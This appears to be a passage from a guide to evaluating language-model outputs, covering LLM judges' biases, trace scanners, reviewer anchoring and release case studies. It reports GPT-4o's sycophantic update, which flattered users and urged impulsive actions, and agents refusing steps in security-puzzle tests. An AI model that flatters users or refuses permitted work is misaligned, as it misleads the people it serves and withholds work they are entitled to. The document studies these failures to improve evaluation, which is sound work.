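Kim's example is consistent with this result, because Kim assumes an R² of 0.7 and works out the saving, while Dorner and colleagues show when an R² that high is impossible. Their limit is looser for a better judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed to a quarter. Judging can also be much easier than answering. For example, a judge that can look up the delivery date and the written refund rule may catch mistakes it would have made without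 them.

In their tests on multiple-choice questions and on MT-Bench, the savings were nearly always less than half. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The savings were somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The models in these tests are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses.

Preferences are even harder to predict. According to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a collection of votes from LMArena. If the judge and the voters each split about evenly between two models, this agreement rate corresponds to an R² of only about 0.13. A team that needs 731 human judgements to confirm a 56% win rate would still need about 630 with GPT-5.2's help. Some of the mismatch arises because people often disagree with one another,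 and no judge can predict a purely personal taste.

### When the better model gets the lower score

A team that skips the correction can even rank its models backwards. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and scores other models by how many of their answers match its own. One model gets the same 80 right and another 5, so it disagrees with the judge only on those 5 and scores 95. A better model gets the same 80 right and another 15, so it scores 85. The better model scores lower because the judge counts each extra correct answer as a mistake.

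Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't meet this condition perfectly. Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of questions, ranked ten leading models in the wrong order when it judged them, but didn't fully reverse the order.

High agreement does little to rule out such mistakes. A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of each model's answers could still overrate one model by five percentage points and underrate another by five, enough to reverse the order of two models almost ten points apart. The shop therefore needs human labels for both its old model and its new one, because a correction that works for the old model may not work for the new one.

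### How judges go wrong

A single judge can be good at some criteria and poor at others. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared LLM judges with experts and crowdworkers on conversations in which one person supports another. Kim reports that agreement between judges and experts ranged from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the conversations. If we treat these values as rough correlations, R² ranges from 0.03 to 0.74, so the judge could save almost none of the human ratings on one criterion and about three-quarters on another.

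The judges did best where experts agreed, usually on clear, observable behaviour. The judges were also much more reliable than crowdworkers. Where experts disagree, a low kappa may reflect an unclear criterion as much as a bad judge. A team with several criteria should estimate R² for each rather than for an overall score.

Judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it, and all eight judges showed this bias.

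The eight judges can't all be justified in favoring their own answers. For the average gap to be 1.22, they must have ranked their own answers about 3.4th on average, while the average place among eight answers is 4.5. An individual judge may still be justified, since the other judges' rankings aren't necessarily right, and a model that has good reasons for its answer might rank it highly for the same reasons. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this problem, since the judges didn't see them here. A judge from a different company than either of the models being compared is a safer choice.

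Automated judges can also be biased by the name of the model credited with a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models judge 30 short blog posts labelled with the true model name, a false one or none. The name "Claude" generally raised a post's scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it. False names changed a post's share of votes by up to 50 percentage points, but changed ratings of specific qualities by at most 12.

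With only ten topics, the exact effect sizes are unreliable, and the effect isn't the same everywhere. In the medical study, revealing the names slightly weakened the judges' preference for their own answers. Removing the names is easy, so teams have no reason to risk leaving them in.

Bias towards a particular style is harder to remove than bias towards an answer's position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges and found style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 but position biases of 0.04 or less, so shuffling the answers addresses the smaller problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found that a preference for long answers was strong in cheap judges but absent in the most capable ones. Teams should test the judge they plan to use instead of assuming that it has every bias reported in older models.

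### Repeating the judgement

A model judge may give a different verdict when it scores the same output again. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three older open models three times each on pairs of conversations from MT-Bench. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

Running the judge several times reduces this noise. When the same three models checked summaries for factual errors, taking the majority of three verdicts raised their accuracy by one to three percentage points. Making each model always give its most likely verdict made the verdicts consistent, but no more accurate than those from a single ordinary run.

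A judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still predict human ratings poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, but their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed with one another almost perfectly. The better judge has an R² of about 0.12, so it would save at most 12% of human ratings. One judge also scored answers 23 points too high on average, and repeating its judgements would not have corrected this.

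Adding different judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 models questions that many people had already answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They then compared the spread of the models' answers to each question with the spread of the human answers. The 32 models together matched the human spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would match it no better than four people would.

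The equivalent of two to four human opinions on every output would still be valuable if the errors averaged out over many outputs, as independent people's errors do. Errors the judges share don't average out, so a panel also needs checking against a human sample. A team that uses a panel should choose judges that make different mistakes. When Li and colleagues took panels of five or seven and replaced one or two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes, the panels became more varied and slightly more accurate.

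### Choosing which outputs people read

Automated scoring can also select outputs for people to read, which is particularly useful for agents' long traces. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with the developer Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free tool that searches traces with programs called scanners. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is being tested, and for attempts to use tools that aren't available.

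The pipeline starts with a broad question and a database of traces. People read some of the traces, turn the question into specific signs to look for, and design a scanner to find them. They check the scanner against human labels before using its results.

Dubois and colleagues describe a test of models' ability to solve computer security puzzles. Scores were unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that the agents had sometimes refused to take important steps. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The researchers then had a language model sort full transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to a refusal that lasted throughout. They first ran it on ten transcripts and found that it sometimes continued the security task instead of grading the attempt.

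Without the initial reading, the team might have concluded that the models lacked the skill to solve the puzzles. The scanner was useful for counting refusals only after people had noticed them.

Scanners also flag things that aren't in the trace. Dubois and colleagues recommend having the scanner cite the relevant lines, so a reviewer can check a flag without reading the whole trace. They also suggest running several models or methods and reading the cases where they disagree. Models often make the same mistakes, so people should also read some of the cases where they agree.

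Finding out what a scanner has missed takes more reading than checking what it flagged. Suppose a scanner flags 50 of 1,247 traces, and reviewers confirm that 40 of those are real refusals. They then read 100 of the other 1,197 traces at random and find no refusals. The refusal rate among unflagged traces could still be almost 3%, which would mean about 35 missed refusals, so the scanner may have found little more than half of all refusals.

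These 150 readings take 210 hours at 84 minutes per 20,000-word trace, compared with about 1,750 hours for the whole collection. The scanner saves almost 90% of the reading but leaves considerable uncertainty about the number of refusals. If the team only wants examples to fix, it can read the flagged traces and skip most of the others.

People can measure an automated judge's reliability with fewer labels if the outputs they read are selected carefully rather than at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and calculates how well the judge agrees with other language models on each. People then label only the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement over all the outputs. The method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to estimate the judge's reliability equally accurately.

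The method assumes that the other models' disagreements with the judge predict people's disagreements with it. Its estimate is also not guaranteed to be right on average. That is reasonable for choosing between judges, but a published failure rate should still come from a sample in which each item's chance of selection is known.

### Reviewers who see the judge's answer

Many review tools show people the judge's label and ask them to approve or correct it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this approach on subjective labelling tasks with 410 people, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. Those who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, but they felt more confident. They also adopted many of the suggestions, which made their labels more like the model's.

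The researchers then measured the accuracy of the model that had made the suggestions. It appeared far more accurate when they used these labels than when they used labels from people who had seen no suggestions. A team that checks an automated judge against labels made with the judge's suggestions is partly comparing the judge with its own output.

Showing reviewers the verdicts of the shop's judge could seriously distort a two-stage study. Suppose reviewers go along with half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected. They will report a failure rate of 11.25% instead of 10%, and the judge's R² will appear to be 0.72 instead of 0.46. The shop will conclude that it needs far fewer human ratings, and the ratings it does collect will no longer fully correct the judge's errors.

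People seem less likely to check an AI's suggestions when rejecting one takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed an AI's labels on tables of emissions data. When they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. People who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors, although they also changed more correct labels.

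The accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three tables made no detectable difference to how people treated the next seven. Designers of review tools therefore can't count on people becoming more careful after seeing the AI make mistakes.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) tries to reduce this reliance by requiring reviewers to choose a label from the rubric, with no button to approve the judge's choice. Agreeing then takes about as much effort as disagreeing, which fits the evidence on corrections. But reviewers still see the judge's label first and could simply select it.

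Reviewers labeling the random subset used to correct a judge's scores should record their labels before they see the judge's. Suggestions didn't save any time in the experiment with 410 people, so hiding them may not slow reviewers down. Suggestions are more useful for finding failures, because a flag can point a reviewer to a sentence they would have skipped.

A team that wants to show suggestions anyway can test reviewers by including some deliberately wrong ones. A reviewer who would normally mislabel one of 20 outputs but accepts wrong suggestions for ten of them isn't checking properly. Comparing ordinary agreement rates with and without suggestions is a much slower test. If reviewers accepted half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected, their agreement with the shop's judge would rise only from 93.5% to about 96.8%, and the team would need about 900 outputs in each group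 to detect the difference reliably.

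## What does each method catch that the others miss?

An LLM judge can match careful reviewers on every criterion in its instructions and still miss a fault that nobody thought to write a criterion for. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described releases that passed their checks and then drew complaints. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the release, while Anthropic's users noticed problems that staff could not at first reproduce.

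### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, automated tests of maths, coding, chat and other skills gave generally good results. In an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

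Accounts differ on how much the testers found. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the testing team found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion stayed outside the formal test results. Neither account mentions testers finding the more dangerous behaviour, such as urging impulsive actions, or estimating how often the model flattered people.

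The A/B test was badly suited to finding flattery. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI also looks at those ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. A model trained to earn approval should do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A reviewer reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery and may notice it more easily. Schulman calls the question understudied, so it is uncertain how much outside reviewers would help.

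An automated test could have caught the sycophancy if OpenAI had decided to look for it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, but OpenAI had none among its release checks. Reviewers could also have counted flattering replies by hand. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Surge AI later found between GPT-4o (9%) and GPT-5 (2%), a team needs to read about 220 replies from each model. At 90 seconds per reply, all 440 take 11 hours. The testers' unease was vague, but it was a good reason to do this count.

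Comparing the update with the version before it would not have revealed the whole problem, because a comparison between two sycophantic models shows only which one is more sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the company went back to a version from late March.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its programming agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes that affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

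On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the tool did by default, because long pauses sometimes made it appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but they couldn't show how much users would mind the worse results. Users said they would rather have the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, an attempt to speed up old sessions introduced a bug. The tool should have discarded its earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept doing so at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and staff use all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments at Anthropic helped hide it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

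Tests that always start a new session would never trigger this bug. A reviewer who reads only final answers could easily miss it too. But a user who has to repeat an instruction several times in one afternoon will probably notice it.

On 16 April, Anthropic released an instruction limiting the model's final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and its comments between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran broader tests, removing lines from the model's instructions to measure the effect of each. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

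The word limits came too late to explain the complaints in March, and their effect would have been hard for one person to notice. Suppose the tool's success rate fell three percentage points, from 80% to 77%. A programmer who gave it 20 tasks a day would see failures rise from an average of 4 a day to 4.6. A team would need about 3,900 tasks for each version to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if it ran both versions on the same tasks. A person could not practically check that many, so the team would need a program to do it.

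Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes similar trouble in August and September 2025, when server bugs made Claude's answers worse. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One bug at first sent only 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. A reviewer reading 100 random replies from that model would have had a 55% chance of seeing even one affected reply, and might not have noticed anything wrong with it.

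Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's next requests were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while most had none. The affected users' complaints could be well founded even though the average quality of replies had barely changed.

### How often are impressions right?

Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. The GPT-4o and Claude Code cases seem to support this, but they are well known because the complaints turned out to be justified, so they can't show how often impressions are right.

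Suppose a company releases 50 updates, 5 of them bad, and its testers feel uneasy about 4 of the bad updates and 15 of the 45 good ones. Only 4 of the 19 updates that made testers uneasy were bad, or 21%. Someone who studies only the failures will see just that testers were uneasy about 4 out of 5. A company can calculate the first figure for its own testers only if it records their impressions before every release, including the releases that go well.

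OpenAI now says it will block a launch because of qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. If it blocked every update that made the testers in this example uneasy, it would stop 15 good updates to prevent 4 bad ones. It would lose much less by using their unease to choose the next test. An update that makes them uneasy has a 21% chance of being bad, which is easily high enough to justify spending 11 hours counting flattering replies.

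Investigations don't always confirm users' complaints. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was getting worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that a dedicated team investigated for a week and found smaller faults but no conclusive large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also complained about slower responses, although delays had fallen overall. People were also connecting Codex to more tools, and these more complicated setups may have given some of them worse results.

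Even this doesn't show that the other complaints were mistaken. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch reports finding the cause of another fault in January 2026. The fault had been in Codex since a release on 1 October 2025, weeks before OpenAI published its findings. It is unclear how many of the complaints it explains.

Other complaints never get a clear answer. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one person reports going back to older models for most work, and another can't tell whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. Neither report is evidence for or against the accuracy of users' impressions.

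### More reading or more automated tests?

Husain and Shankar think that most teams should read more outputs. In their own projects, they spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, and the advice on hamel.dev is to expect most of this effort to go into understanding failures rather than building automated checks. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) warns against letting a language model do the first reading. If users keep mentioning "lag", for example, the model might file their comments under general performance issues, and the team would miss a recurring complaint about slow responses.

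Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and teacher, argues in *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025) that many teams make the opposite mistake and rely on human judgement for too long. They put off automated tests because they think they need 100 or 1,000 examples and carefully designed metrics, so people read dozens of outputs after every update. Ng suggests starting with perhaps five examples and improving the test over time, while people continue to review outputs.

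Ng differs from Husain and Shankar mostly in emphasis. Ng wants teams to keep adjusting a test until it ranks versions as a skilled human judge would. Part 1 of Ng's *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis* (2025) recommends examining a handful of outputs by hand before deciding what to measure, and Part 2 (2025) suggests reading a few traces informally before a more rigorous analysis. Husain and Shankar favour automated checks wherever a few lines of code can detect the error.

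Husain and Shankar differ more from Ng on how much to read at the start. They want people to annotate at least 30 traces by hand before an AI agent suggests anything, while Ng is content with a handful. If a failure affects 10% of outputs, a random sample of five traces has a 41% chance of including at least one example, compared with 96% for a sample of 30.

A five-example test will also usually miss an update that breaks 5% of answers. But a small test takes almost no effort to repeat, and the team can keep adding to it. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, because changes made early in development tend to have large effects.

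How soon a team should automate also depends on how often it changes its product. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour checking 20 outputs after every change. According to hamel.dev, an LLM judge needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. At the reviewer's pace of 90 seconds per output, labelling 100 examples takes 2.5 hours, and maintenance might take another hour a week. A team that makes one change a week would never recover the time spent labelling, but a team that makes five would save an hour and a half each week and break even during the second week.

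Ng accepts tests that measure only part of a system's performance, provided the results correlate with its overall quality. Users' ratings, for example, are often a useful sign of quality, but they became less reliable when OpenAI trained GPT-4o to earn them. A team that uses a narrow score to improve its product should therefore keep reading outputs that score well.

### A 40-hour budget

Suppose a team has 40 reviewer hours to examine a new model before it replaces the old one. The team could spend 8 hours on open reading, 24 on blind comparisons and 8 on discussion.

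A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each output, close to the 82 seconds that Rashkin and colleagues measured, can read 320 outputs in eight hours. If a failure affects 1% of outputs, the reviewer has a 96% chance of reading at least one case of it, and an 89% chance of noticing one if they overlook 30% of the cases they read. If a failure affects 0.1% of outputs, the chance of reading a case is only 27%.

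If each comparison takes 5.2 minutes, the median for the student story readers, 24 hours is enough for 277 comparisons. By Lee's formula, that many comparisons give the shop a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of about 60%, if the judgements are independent and none are ties. If the answers are short enough to compare in 79 seconds, the same 24 hours are enough for about 1,090 comparisons, which can detect a win rate of 55%.

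If the shop wants to know what its customers would prefer, it should divide the 277 comparisons among many people, though each will need some training. If the judgements were as correlated as in the story study, 277 judgements from four people would give only about as much information as 35 independent ones.

By Kim's formula, an LLM judge with an R² of 0.5 could at best make the 277 judgements as informative as 554, which would lower the smallest detectable win rate to about 57%. With an R² of 0.13, roughly GPT-5.2's level on LMArena votes, it could fall only to about 59%.

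Some automated judges would add little to human review. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, an automated judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, whereas people chose it 55.2% of the time. Because the judge almost always gave the same verdict, its choices could explain at most about 2% of the variation in people's choices. When the two models were DeepSeek's, the judge favoured the reasoning model in 95% of pairs, although readers leaned towards the other one.

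Four people can use the remaining eight hours for a two-hour discussion, which is enough time for 24 disagreements from the earlier reading at five minutes each. To find disagreements, some outputs must be read by more than one person. If each person reads 80 outputs, including 20 that everyone reads, the group covers 260 different outputs instead of 320. Its chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs falls only from 96% to 93%.

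The reading and discussion should come before the comparisons. If reviewers find that the new model flatters customers or misreads refund deadlines, they can record those faults for every pair. A team that starts with the comparisons may have to go through them again.

The best split depends on what the shop most needs to know. In the table, a failure counts as findable if reviewers have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once, and a win rate counts as detectable if the chance of detecting it is 90%.

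| Main purpose | Hours reading | Hours comparing | Hours discussing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single priority | 8 | 24 | 8 | Finds failures above about 1%; detects a 60% win rate |
| Find unknown failures | 36 | 0 | 4 | Finds failures above about 0.2% |
| Estimate how often a known failure occurs | 32 | 0 | 8 | Measures a 5% failure rate to within about 1.2 percentage points |
| Choose between two models | 4 | 34 | 2 | Finds failures above about 2%; detects a 58% win rate |

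To estimate a failure rate, reviewers should hold the discussion first, so that they agree on a definition before they start counting.

The first few hours of each kind of work are the most valuable. One hour of reading gives reviewers a 33% chance of seeing a failure that affects 1% of outputs, but the eighth hour adds only two percentage points. Spending all 40 hours on comparisons would lower the smallest detectable win rate from 60% to about 57.5% and leave the shop with no time set aside to look for failures.

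The faults reviewers can find in eight hours also depend on where the outputs come from. If all 320 are replies to new conversations, reviewers will never see a fault like Claude Code's, which appeared only after a user had been away for an hour. The shop could give the new model to a few customers first and set aside two of the eight hours to read their conversations. That is enough time for 80 short ones, including some that customers left and later resumed.
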